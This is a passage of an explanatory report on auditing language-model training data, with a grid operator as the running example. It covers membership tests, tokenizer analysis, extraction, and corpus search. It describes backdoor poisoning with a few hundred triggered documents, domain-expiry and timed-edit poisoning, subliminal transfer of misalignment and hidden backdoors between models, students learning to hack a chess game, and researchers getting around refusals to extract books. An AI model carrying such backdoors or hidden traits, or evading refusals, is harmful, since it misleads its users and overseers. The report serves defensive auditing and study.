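| Reference model | AUC for one document | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model as it was before mid-training | 0.603 | 87 |
| A model trained on the same data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
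| The near-perfect reference | 0.767 | 13 |

An auditor needs a model close to the counterfactual one, though not an exact match. Tests with no reference model had AUCs of at most 0.566.

The choice of controls matters even more. Most of the inserted text came from scientific papers, and training on it also improved the model's predictions for unseen papers. This improvement was larger than the effect of training on a given paper. When the researchers compared 13 unseen papers with unseen Stack Exchange posts, the test falsely indicated in more than 99.9% of trials that the model had trained on the papers. Pooling more documents does not correct this kind of mismatch between the tested documents and the controls, and it makes the wrong result look more certain.

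To use dataset inference, the operator would need dozens of leaked documents and a comparable set that never leaked. If intruders had copied a random half of the control room's files, the other half would be an ideal comparison set, but intruders rarely choose files at random.

*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, presented at ICML in 2026, takes a different approach to pooling. Its method selects likely training documents from a set of candidates, with a guaranteed limit on the expected share of wrong picks. It first gives each candidate a *p*-value, which is roughly the share of documents known to be outside the training data whose scores suggest training use at least as strongly. It then estimates how many of the candidates are training data and uses that estimate to adjust the *p*-values.

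The last step is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to limit false discoveries. With 1,000 candidates and a limit of 5%, the procedure selects 100 documents only if the 100th smallest *p*-value is at most 0.05 × 100/1,000, or 0.005. For it to select 200, the 200th smallest must be at most 0.01. The procedure selects the largest number of documents that meets this condition.

This handles the "bad" model well. If the model behaves oddly on one unused document, the list contains one mistake, but its overall error rate is still controlled. For the guarantee to hold, the known unseen documents must resemble the unused candidates. The guarantee also applies only to the list as a whole, so it cannot show whether a particular document on the list was in the corpus.

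The method may also select very few documents when the scores are weak. Banaei and colleagues combined similar *p*-values with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, without the adjustment step. In pools where half the documents were training data, their basic test selected none of the training documents at a 5% limit. Their refined test selected about 54 of the 4,832 training documents, along with three unused ones.

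*Evidencing Unauthorized Training Data from AI Generated Content using Information Isotopes* (Qi, Yin et al., 2025) reports much better results using only a model's text output. The researchers show a model part of a document and ask it to pick out the original wording from a group of expressions with the same meaning, which they call "information isotopes". For nouns, commercial models succeeded 76.1% of the time on articles that the team treated as training data and 54.5% of the time on others. Accuracy exceeded 99% when the researchers pooled 40 passages.

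However, the articles presumed to be training data were from 2022 and the others were from 2024. A model trained on other 2022 news, but not on these articles, might also predict their wording better than that of the 2024 articles. The researchers confirmed that the older articles were in Common Crawl, but that doesn't establish which of them each developer used. The 99% figure therefore measures how well the method separates older news from newer news, which may not be the same as separating used articles from unused ones.

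### Ready-made and invisible canaries

Some documents already contain random strings that can serve as canaries. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) uses strings such as shortened web links, cryptocurrency addresses and hashes, which are fixed-length codes computed from files. Anyone who knows a string's format can generate any number of new ones, which provide the controls that ordinary documents lack, even for models that already exist.

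The researchers took 100 such identifiers from each dataset under test and generated 127 alternatives for each one. If a model never trained on the identifiers, their ranks among the alternatives should be spread evenly from 1 to 128. In tests on three Pythia models and one OLMo model, the researchers detected every dataset that the developers had used, with *p*-values below 0.01, and flagged none of the held-out ones. A single identifier often provided no useful evidence. For identifiers from Stack Exchange, basic tests on the largest Pythia model did barely better than guessing, and the evidence appeared only when the researchers combined several tests over many identifiers.

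The alternatives must have exactly the same format as the real strings. If the real hashes use lower-case letters and the generated ones use capitals, the test can flag a dataset that the developer never used. People also often copy hashes from a software project into forums and other projects. A positive result is therefore good evidence that the hash was in the corpus, but the developer may have got it from a source other than the suspect dataset.

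The operator could try this if the leaked plan came with a long list of file hashes. Equipment serial numbers probably wouldn't work, because manufacturers often issue them in sequence, so a model could partly predict them.

Authors can add marks that readers won't notice to documents that future models may be trained on. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) builds these marks from Unicode characters that don't show on screen. Each mark consists of a cue and a reply. The author receives *K* marks, picks one at random and inserts it throughout a collection of documents. The author also records a cryptographic commitment, a short fingerprint that allows any later switch of marks to be detected.

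To test a model, an auditor gives it text containing the cue and checks whether it produces the reply, then does the same with the unused marks. If the real mark ranks among the top *k*, the false positive rate is at most *k*/*K*, as in the canary test. The auditor needs only the model's text output. The marks also survived six standard data-cleaning pipelines, including FineWeb's.

So far the researchers have shown this only for fine-tuning, and the model has to see the mark many times. When they fine-tuned on 1,000 blog posts, a Llama model began to reproduce the reply reliably once about 40 posts (4%) carried the mark, and a Mistral model needed about 60 (6%). In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 40 marked pages of 1,000 tokens each would be about one part in 375 million. Whether a model would retain a mark at that level is an open question.

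### Near-copies

Many documents exist online in several slightly different versions, such as a news agency story that a newspaper prints with a new first paragraph. If a developer trained a model on one version, a test may also flag the others. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by separately varying whether a model was trained on an exact text and whether it was trained on near-copies of it.

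Researchers fine-tuned many copies of a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights on news articles. They calibrated the test in the usual way, on articles with no near-copies in the training data, aiming for a false positive rate of 1%. When articles were not in the training data but had near-copies there, the test wrongly flagged 99.7% of them as training data.

The overall false positive rate depends on how common near-copies are. If 10% of the unused articles in a pool had near-copies in the training data, the rate would be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 99.7%, or about 11%. Removing duplicates before training did not solve the problem. At a 5% threshold, versions that differed enough to survive the filter still caused false positives more than 90% of the time. Paraphrases with almost no wording in common did so only 10% of the time at the same threshold, so the main cause is shared wording.

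An auditor could set a stricter threshold to account for near-copies. In a simpler version of the test, this lowered the worst-case false positive rate from 88% to 5%. But the share of exact matches it caught also fell, from 34% to zero without near-copies and from 99% to 17% with them.

The models in this study were fine-tuned on the articles, which probably leaves stronger traces than a single pass in pre-training. The logical problem applies to pre-training too, since calibrating a test on texts without near-copies doesn't show how it performs on texts that have them. This problem matters most to a claimant who has to prove that a developer used one particular version, perhaps because only that version was under licence. The grid operator would be almost as worried by a near-copy of its plan as by the plan itself. In the study, tests detected the presence of some version very reliably,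 with an AUC of 0.98.

### Why a negative result does not prove absence

Suppose the operator thinks there is a 50% chance that the plan was in the corpus. It somehow obtains a reference model as good as the one Banaei and colleagues had, runs their basic test at a 1% false positive rate, and gets a negative result. The test misses 96.2% of documents that the model saw once, and it clears 99% of unused ones. The chance that the plan was in the corpus is now

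0.962 / (0.962 + 0.99) ≈ 49.3%

so the operator has learned almost nothing. If it somehow knew that any use would have involved eight copies, the test would miss only about 21% of such cases, and the chance would fall to about 18%. But a buyer has no way of knowing how many copies a developer would have used.

A test may also miss a document that was used because the test is poor. In the study by Banaei and colleagues, the tests without a reference model did little better than guessing, although the researchers could measure the effect of training on the same documents by other means. Small edits can also hide a document. When Duan and colleagues changed a tiny fraction of the tokens in training texts, the tests often classified the altered texts as unused more confidently than they did texts that really were unused.

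A document's effect on the model can also fade during training. Banaei and colleagues tracked documents that the model saw early in mid-training and found that at most 21% of the peak effect remained by the end of that stage. A canary that doesn't rank near the top doesn't prove that the developer left the document out. A filter may have removed the hidden string and kept the visible text, or the model may have seen the string too few times to retain it.

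To draw a firm conclusion from a negative result, an auditor would need to know how often the test misses this particular document in models trained on it. Measuring that would require training copies of the model with the document included, and an outsider can't train copies with or without it.

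## Estimating what the corpus contained from the finished model

An auditor can run a membership test only on a specific document. To learn what else was in the corpus, the auditor can study the tokenizer, which is the file that turns text into tokens, or try to extract passages of training text from the model.

### Proportions from the order of merges

The tokenizer comes with any open-weight model. Developers of closed models often publish theirs too, so that customers can estimate the cost of a query.

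Most developers build the token list with an algorithm called byte-pair encoding. It starts with a sample of text split into single bytes, which in English are single characters. It counts how often each neighbouring pair occurs, merges the most common pair into a new token, and counts again. If *t* followed by *h* is the most common pair, every *t h* becomes *th*, and a later round may merge *th* and *e*. The tokenizer file lists these merges in order, so it records which pair was most common at each stage.

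Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, worked backwards from this order to the make-up of the text. Suppose a developer built a tokenizer from a mix of English and computer code, with an unknown share α of English. An auditor takes a public sample of each and counts three pairs per 1,000 characters (the numbers are invented):

| Pair | English | Code |
|---|---|---|
| *t* + *h* | 30 | 5 |
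| *i* + *n* | 20 | 10 |
| semicolon + line break | 0 | 50 |

If the first merge in the file is *t* + *h*, that pair was at least as common in the mix as a semicolon and line break:

30α + 5(1 − α) ≥ 50(1 − α)

This gives α ≥ 60%. If the second merge is the semicolon and line break, that pair was at least as common as *i* + *n*:

50(1 − α) ≥ 20α + 10(1 − α)

This gives α ≤ 67%. Two merges have already narrowed the share of English to between 60% and 67%.

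A real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges, and each one gives an inequality for every pair that lost. Some inequalities will conflict, because the auditor's samples are not the developer's text. The method therefore lets any inequality fail by some amount and finds the proportions that minimise the sum of these amounts. This is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem.

The researchers tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixes. With five languages, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points per language, compared with about 20 points for random guessing. With five kinds of mostly English text (web pages, books, Wikipedia, code and academic papers), it was about 1.3 points. Languages are easier to separate because their common pairs differ, whereas books and web pages in English share most of their vocabulary. The error also depends on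 how closely the auditor's samples match the training data. When the researchers estimated a mix of web pages in ten languages using samples from Wikipedia, the typical error rose from about 0.015 points to 1.7.

The researchers then applied the method to commercial tokenizers. They estimated that 39% of the text used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English, up from 3.2% for GPT-3.5's. They also estimated that 63% of the text used to train GPT-3.5's tokenizer was code.

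### The tokenizer may come from different text

These estimates describe the text that the developer used to build the tokenizer, which may not resemble the model's training data. For Meta's first LLaMA model, Hayase and colleagues estimated that books made up 23.1% of the tokenizer's text, whereas Meta had reported 4.5% for the model's training data. The researchers suspect that Meta built the tokenizer mainly from books because books use more standard vocabulary than the web.

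Developers also reuse tokenizers. According to *Introducing gpt-oss*, OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models on mostly English text but used an extended version of GPT-4o's token list. An auditor who applied the method to gpt-oss would infer a much more multilingual mix than the one OpenAI describes.

The grid operator could easily run into this problem. Llama 3's tokenizer starts with 100,000 merges copied from GPT-3.5's, and Meta added only the last 27,744, so most of the merge list reflects text that OpenAI chose years earlier for another model. Hayase and colleagues estimated that 48.5% of the text behind Meta's additions was not in English. Meta reports that about 8% of the Llama 3.1 corpus was multilingual. Both figures could be right, since Meta probably added the merges to handle more languages, but an auditor who used the first to estimate the corpus's multilingual share would overestimate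 it about sixfold.

### Odd tokens

Single tokens can also be informative, especially rare ones. In *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026) ask whether a tokenizer's training text included a particular dataset. They look at which strings became tokens rather than the order of merges, which they argue mostly reflects the overall mix of data and adds little evidence about any one dataset.

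If a string needs 1,000 occurrences to get onto the tokenizer's list of tokens and the rest of the text contains it 300 times, a dataset with another 800 would push it over the threshold. Finding the string on the list is then evidence that the developer used the dataset. A word like "the" would be on the list anyway, so finding it there proves nothing. To learn which tokens are rare, the researchers train between 8 and 20 tokenizers of their own on similar data. Their test did better overall than the best earlier one, but its results at low false positive rates were mixed. It also needs a large dataset, because one leaked network plan would rarely push a string over the threshold.

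The best-known odd tokens are in the token list that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, had experts label every Chinese token of more than two characters. Of about 1,660 such tokens, 46.6% were related to gambling, pornography or other junk. GPT-4's list had none.

The researchers also tried to estimate how much of the training text was polluted. Tokens that come later in a tokenizer's list tend to be rarer, so they measured this relationship on public datasets and used it to estimate a token's frequency from its position. On mC4, a public multilingual dataset, their method estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text was polluted, while the true figure was 2.14%. For GPT-4o, they estimated that pages related to one Japanese adult film actress made up about 0.5% of the Chinese data. When they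 mixed such pages into a public dataset at that rate and built a tokenizer, the actress's name came out at position 181,497, close to its position of 185,946 in OpenAI's list. This result is consistent with the 0.5% estimate, though only OpenAI could confirm it.

It is less clear whether the same junk was in the model's training data. GPT-4o could repeat only 54% of the junk tokens on request, compared with 96% of normal Chinese tokens. A model has no direct access to the characters in a token, so it has to learn what the token stands for from training text that contains it. The usual explanation, given in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026), is that these "glitch tokens" were common in the tokenizer's training text but too rare in the model's. That would suggest OpenAI filtered out much of the junk before training. Zhang and colleagues suspect instead that the junk was in the pre-training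 corpus but missing from later rounds of training, and the token list is consistent with both explanations.

Open weights allow a closer look at the training data, but the results are hard to interpret. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* found groups of ethically concerning words that stood out strongly in the output weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Chinese model, and took this as a sign that the words were over-represented in training. A forum post, *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, used the gpt-oss weights to pick out odd tokens and concluded that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on phrases from adult websites. A reader objected that the post's measure, the size of the numbers stored for each token, depends on many other things and would need controlled experiments to support it.

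### Getting passages out of a model

Extraction means getting a model to reproduce its training text. In the standard test, a researcher gives the model 50 tokens of a text and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. A researcher with no particular text in mind can instead have the model generate a great deal of output, then search a large collection of web text for long matches. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, recovered gigabytes of training data from open models. They also found a way to make ChatGPT emit training data at 150 times its usual rate, which showed that training the model to act as an assistant had not removed what it had memorised.

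A long exact match is strong evidence that a passage was in the training data because the model has to get every token right. Even if it gave each correct token a 90% chance, it would reproduce 50 in a row only 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5% of the time. With unfamiliar prose the chance is far smaller. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) count a passage as extracted only if the model has at least a one in 1,000 chance of reproducing it. When they tested Llama models on a novel published after the models were trained, no 50-token passage reached one in a quadrillion, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations.

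Short matches are much weaker evidence than long ones. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 from entries dated after its cutoff. The model correctly continued 7.5% of the training passages for 10 tokens, and about 1.8% of the new ones, so about a quarter of the apparent successes would have happened without memorisation. For 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

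### How much text researchers have recovered

The amount a model memorises varies enormously from one text to another. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers are known to have used. Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. Even Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised the most, could reproduce only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from the collection. Yet it had memorised almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. The researchers used it to generate a nearly exact copy of the whole Harry Potter novel, starting from the first few words. No model had memorised more than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers who sued Meta.

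Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried the same with commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue, counting only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. From the first Harry Potter novel, they recovered 95.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% with Grok 3 and 4.0% with GPT-4.1. The longest passage was 9,070 words long. For Claude and GPT-4.1, they first had to get around the models' refusals, and GPT-4.1 still refused to continue after the first chapter. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them. In most of their experiments with copyrighted books, the researchers recovered 10% or less. With a novel published after all four models' training cutoffs, none of the models got past the opening.

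Researchers disagree about some higher figures. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on novels, tested them on 81 other books, and reported that a model could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, accepts the longest passages, some of them hundreds of words, as real extraction but rejects the percentages. The fine-tuning study counted any match of five or more words, although the usual minimum is about 37. It also gave the models detailed plot summaries and generated roughly 100 times as much text as each book contains. It removed five-word overlaps with the prompts but ran no comparison with books the models could not have seen, so nobody can tell how much of the 85–90% is chance. Cooper worked on both of the book studies above and so has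 a stake in the method, but the Wikipedia results support the objection to short matches.

Extraction can also miss much of what a model has memorised. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared the probabilities that Llama 3.1 70B gave to passages of *The Da Vinci Code* with those it gave to a later novel by the same author. By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5% of the older book. But only 12.3% of the book would be likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts, and some memorised passages would take longer than the age of the universe to extract. An auditor who has the weights and a copy of the text can compute these probabilities, but one without a copy sees only what the model is likely to produce.

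### Why the recovered text is not a fair sample

Carlini and colleagues found that texts that appear many times in a corpus are much easier to extract. Cooper and colleagues saw this in their book study when they tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model trained without whole copyrighted books. From one book of essays they could extract only a few passages, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. The model had presumably learned these from other sources. So a recovered passage shows that the wording was in the corpus, but not which book or website it came from.

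This also makes it nearly impossible to estimate a corpus's composition by counting the texts recovered from the model. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 popular texts that each appear hundreds of times and a billion ordinary pages that each appear once. If an auditor recovers half of the popular texts and one in a million of the ordinary pages, the sample will contain 5,000 popular texts and 1,000 ordinary pages. Popular texts make up 83% of this sample but only about one in 100,000 of the distinct texts in the corpus. The auditor could correct for this by giving the ordinary pages more weight, but would need to know the recovery rate for each kind of text, which can't be measured without the corpus.

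### Searching an open corpus

When the corpus is open, an auditor can count and search it directly. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) matches a model's output to trillions of tokens of its training text. It finds the longest stretches of the output that appear word for word in the corpus, retrieves documents that contain them, and ranks the documents by how closely their wording fits.

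The search is fast because it uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. Since the list is sorted, each comparison rules out half of the remaining positions, so finding a phrase in a corpus the size of Olmo 3's takes about 43 comparisons. If the operator's supplier had released its corpus, the operator could search it for a distinctive sentence from the leaked plan. Finding no match would mean that the exact sentence was not in the released text, which is a clearer negative result than any test on the finished model gives.

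A match between a model's output and a document does not show that the document caused the output. Suppose the model writes "prove the line dead before applying earths" in a switching plan, and a search finds that phrase in forty safety manuals. The model could have learned it from any of them, or put it together from similar instructions. A document could also lead the model to draft a plan that opens the wrong breaker, even if the plan and the document share no phrases. To identify a cause, an auditor would need to estimate how the model would have behaved if it had been trained without the document.

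Researchers have run into both problems. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code snippets with renamed variables. It did well on 7-token snippets, but on those longer than 15 tokens it fell 30 to 45 points behind another method on a score for how high the true source ranked. Each new name broke the matching text into short fragments that many documents shared. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the same approach to study moral judgements by OLMo 2 32B. Of the words that matched training text, 86% were in the model's reasoning and only about 1% in the decision itself. Some of this gap is expected because a decision takes up few words, but the matches do little to explain why the model decided as it did.

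### What the grid operator could learn

The operator wanted to know how much of the corpus was electrical engineering, and in which languages. If the supplier built its own tokenizer, the merge list would give a good estimate of the languages in the tokenizer's training text. The operator could compare this estimate with the supplier's data statement, but a mismatch might only mean that the supplier trained the tokenizer and the model on different text. Estimating the share of engineering text would be much harder. If it were 0.1%, the operator couldn't distinguish it from zero, because the typical error for kinds of English text was 1.3 percentage points even in controlled tests.

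The operator could also give the model the first 50 tokens of passages from public safety rules and equipment manuals, and check which ones it continues word for word. This could show that certain texts were in the corpus, probably the most widely copied ones. An 8-billion-weight model would complete fewer passages than the large models in the book studies. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of one book of essays, but most of it could not be extracted from the 8-billion-weight version. The operator could run the same test on the leaked plan, though a failure to continue it would be only weak evidence that the plan was not in the corpus.

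Finding documents that the operator doesn't already have would be harder still. The operator could have the model generate millions of words and search a public web archive for long matches, but most matches would be boilerplate and famous quotations. Even if the model reproduced an attacker's 250 pages, the operator would recognise them as training text only if the archive also held a copy.

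## Content that a search of the corpus can miss

Suppose the supplier relents and gives the grid operator the whole corpus. The operator can now search all 15 trillion tokens for its leaked plan. It may also be able to find material that would make the model misbehave, depending on what that material looks like. Copies of text already identified as harmful are the easiest to find. Other harmful text looks innocent on its own, and researchers have found that even lists of random-looking numbers can change a model's behaviour.

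### Matching against known material

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, December 2023) reported that LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, linked to child sexual abuse images. Each of the dataset's 5.8 billion entries gives the web address of an image, a caption and a few scores, one of which estimates how likely the image is to be pornographic. The dataset doesn't contain the images themselves, so developers download them from those addresses.

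In an interview with Hendrix, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023), Thiel explained how he searched for child abuse images at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that could not legally look for them by eye. He sent the web addresses of the images with the highest pornography scores to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that computes a fingerprint of each image and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. The fingerprint is perceptual, meaning that it changes little if someone resizes the image. Thiel passed any matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff could lawfully view and confirm them.

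Thiel then looked for entries that resembled the confirmed images in theme and found hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA. A classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, also picked out possible abuse images that were not on any list. Thiel had to choose candidates in this way because PhotoDNA allowed five queries a second by default, and checking the whole dataset at that rate would have taken about 37 years.

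The search found 3,226 suspected images, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. The true number was probably higher, because about 30% of the addresses Thiel checked no longer worked, and developers may have downloaded and trained on those images before the addresses stopped working.

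LAION, the non-profit that built the dataset, withdrew it at once. LAION had filtered the data with its own classifier and keywords, but Thiel told Hendrix that a child-safety organisation could have helped it remove every known image while building the dataset. The withdrawal did not change the models that developers had already trained on the data. Thiel estimated that thousands of models were based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and at the end of 2023 he knew of no platform that had removed them. He also noted that he could search the data only because LAION had published it.

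This kind of search needs a list of known bad items. Child protection organisations have spent years building theirs, but nobody has a list of documents that would make a model draft a dangerous switching plan.

### Addresses whose content changes

The content at a web address can change after somebody lists it, so a list of addresses doesn't establish what a developer trained on. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that an attacker could exploit this by buying expired domain names, which gives the buyer control of everything at their old addresses. They calculated that $60 would have bought control of about 40,000 images, or 0.01%, of LAION-400M, a smaller relative of LAION-5B. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets, depending on the dataset, and older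 datasets were generally more exposed. The team knew of no real attack of this kind.

When a dataset lists the web addresses of images instead of storing the images, two developers who download it a year apart may train on different images, because the content at an address can change. An auditor who visits the addresses later may see a third version, so finding nothing wrong there doesn't rule out problems in the images that either developer used.

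Carlini and colleagues recommended that datasets include a hash of each item, so that anyone downloading it can reject content that has changed. Six of the ten datasets now do this. But an ordinary hash changes completely even if a website only resizes an image, so developers also lose some harmless images.

LAION computed hashes for its images in early 2023 and later used them to clean the dataset. It compared them with 16.2 million hashes from child protection organisations, which let it find matches without visiting any suspect addresses, including images that had since disappeared from the web. In August 2024, LAION (2024) released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. It had removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had reported.

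LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the number of links to known abuse images, because many of the links are probably dead. But its method finds only exact copies. A list of 3,114 hashes from Thiel produced 1,714 matches, which suggests that exact matching misses a good deal. Anyone could compare the old and new lists to find the links to illegal images, so LAION removed tens of millions of other entries at the same time to hide them.

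Text corpora have a milder version of the problem. Common Crawl stores copies of pages, so later changes don't affect what a developer gets from it. But a stored copy can preserve content that was online only briefly. Carlini and colleagues found that Wikipedia's snapshots visited articles in a predictable order, so somebody could time a malicious edit to land just before an article was copied. The edit would stay in the archive even if moderators reverted it minutes later, and an auditor who checked the live article would see nothing wrong. The grid operator therefore needs the text itself, or at least a hash of each document. The supplier must have fixed these hashes before training, which makes them a simple kind of commitment.

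### Documents that matter only with a trigger

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's figure of 250 documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%. That would make large models hard to attack, because 0.1% of a huge corpus is still a huge amount of text. Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

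The researchers pre-trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, on about 20 tokens per weight. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of data, and trained every configuration with three random seeds, for 72 models in all. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after a particular trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. They chose it partly because they could measure it without post-training.

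The attack's success was measured by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text had visibly broken down. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000.

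| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per weight | Share of tokens in 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights | 12 billion | 20 | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion weights | 260 billion | 20 | 0.00016% |
| The grid operator's model (not tested) | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 0.0000028% |

The operator's model is well outside the tested range. It is smaller than the largest model in the study, but its corpus is nearly 60 times as large as that model's, and no model in the study trained on more than 40 tokens per weight. Some other results suggest that extra clean text matters little. When the researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights to accept harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. But fine-tuning on 100,000 examples is very different from pre-training on 15 trillion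 tokens.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training would survive realistic post-training, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. In a separate experiment, they gave a Pythia model a backdoor that switched its language from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned text into the data. They also did not test complex behaviours. Writing gibberish is much simpler to learn than drafting a plausible switching plan with one wrong breaker in it, and nobody knows whether the harder behaviour would take more poisoned documents. They put the poisoned documents straight into the training data, so they did not measure how many would have got past a developer's filters.

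The study is therefore good evidence that a very small share of a corpus can change a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that 250 documents could sabotage a power grid. Such a small share is also very hard to find in a search. If 250 of the operator's 15 billion pages were malicious, an inspector reading pages at random would have to read about 42 million for an even chance of seeing one. At a minute each, that would take about 350 working years. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless page in 1,000 would produce 15 million false alarms.

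The inspector would also have to recognise a malicious page. Pages of gibberish are easy to spot, and ordinary quality filters might remove them. But a page that teaches a model to respond to one substation's name in a certain way could look like any other technical document. It does harm only when that name comes up while the model is in use, and the inspector doesn't know which name to look for. Searching for unusual phrases that recur across a few hundred pages would mostly turn up product names and forum signatures.

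The trigger may not be in the corpus. Souly and colleagues cite research in which a model learned a secret response to a prompt even though neither the prompt nor the response was in its training data. They conclude that defenders can't rely on filtering alone, and suggest also testing the finished model for backdoors.

### Traits that pass through numbers

Developers increasingly use distillation, which means training one model (the student) on text written by another (the teacher). *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, Nature, April 2026) showed that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits, which the researchers call subliminal learning.

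In the main experiment, the teacher was GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, instructed to love owls. The researchers asked it to continue lists of numbers and collected 30,000 replies. They threw out every reply that contained anything except numbers and basic punctuation, then kept 10,000 of the rest. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the student, on these replies and asked it for its favourite animal in 50 different ways. The student chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning. The researchers saw similar shifts for other animals and for trees. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

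They then tested a more worrying trait, misalignment. The teacher was a version of GPT-4.1 that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure computer code, and it sometimes gave malicious answers to ordinary questions. It wrote lists of numbers, and the researchers removed any list that contained one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining lists gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers.

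The effect also appeared with more realistic data. The misaligned teacher wrote out solutions to school mathematics problems, and the researchers discarded the 56% that had a wrong answer or any hint of misalignment. The student trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, and some recommended murder.

To check whether the filters had missed subtle references to the trait, the researchers read the most common outputs themselves and asked a language model to judge the data. They also put the data into a model's prompt instead of training on it, in case the model could detect hints that people couldn't. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait, so an inspector who read every line of such a dataset would probably approve it.

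*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found the same effect in ordinary prose. A teacher model with a favourite animal paraphrased existing text, and a student built from the same model acquired the preference by training on the paraphrases. The paraphrases kept the meaning of the original text, and keyword analysis found no trace of the animal in them. Paraphrased prose is closer to what a corpus contains than lists of numbers are, since developers often have models rewrite web pages for training.

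A hidden trait can also be a backdoor. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. They then trained a student on the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names or French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none of those with male names. In another experiment, students trained on numbers learned to cheat at chess. They tried to hack the game in 58.3% of episodes, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

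Both experiments made transfer easier by training the students on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which contain more information than the text alone. The researchers also transferred the French backdoor using only the numbers, without the probabilities, but they used a different teacher and 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000. They stress that the amount of transfer depends heavily on the set-up.

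### Why the student must resemble the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher acquires its trait in one small training step, Δ. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the original model's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to a small change in each weight. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, it moves in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this direction and the teacher's own step is

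Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the trait, and it moves towards the trait except in special cases. The input affects J, but the argument holds for any input, including one unrelated to the trait. If the student had started from different weights, its outputs would have differed from the teacher's for many reasons besides Δ, and the argument would fail.

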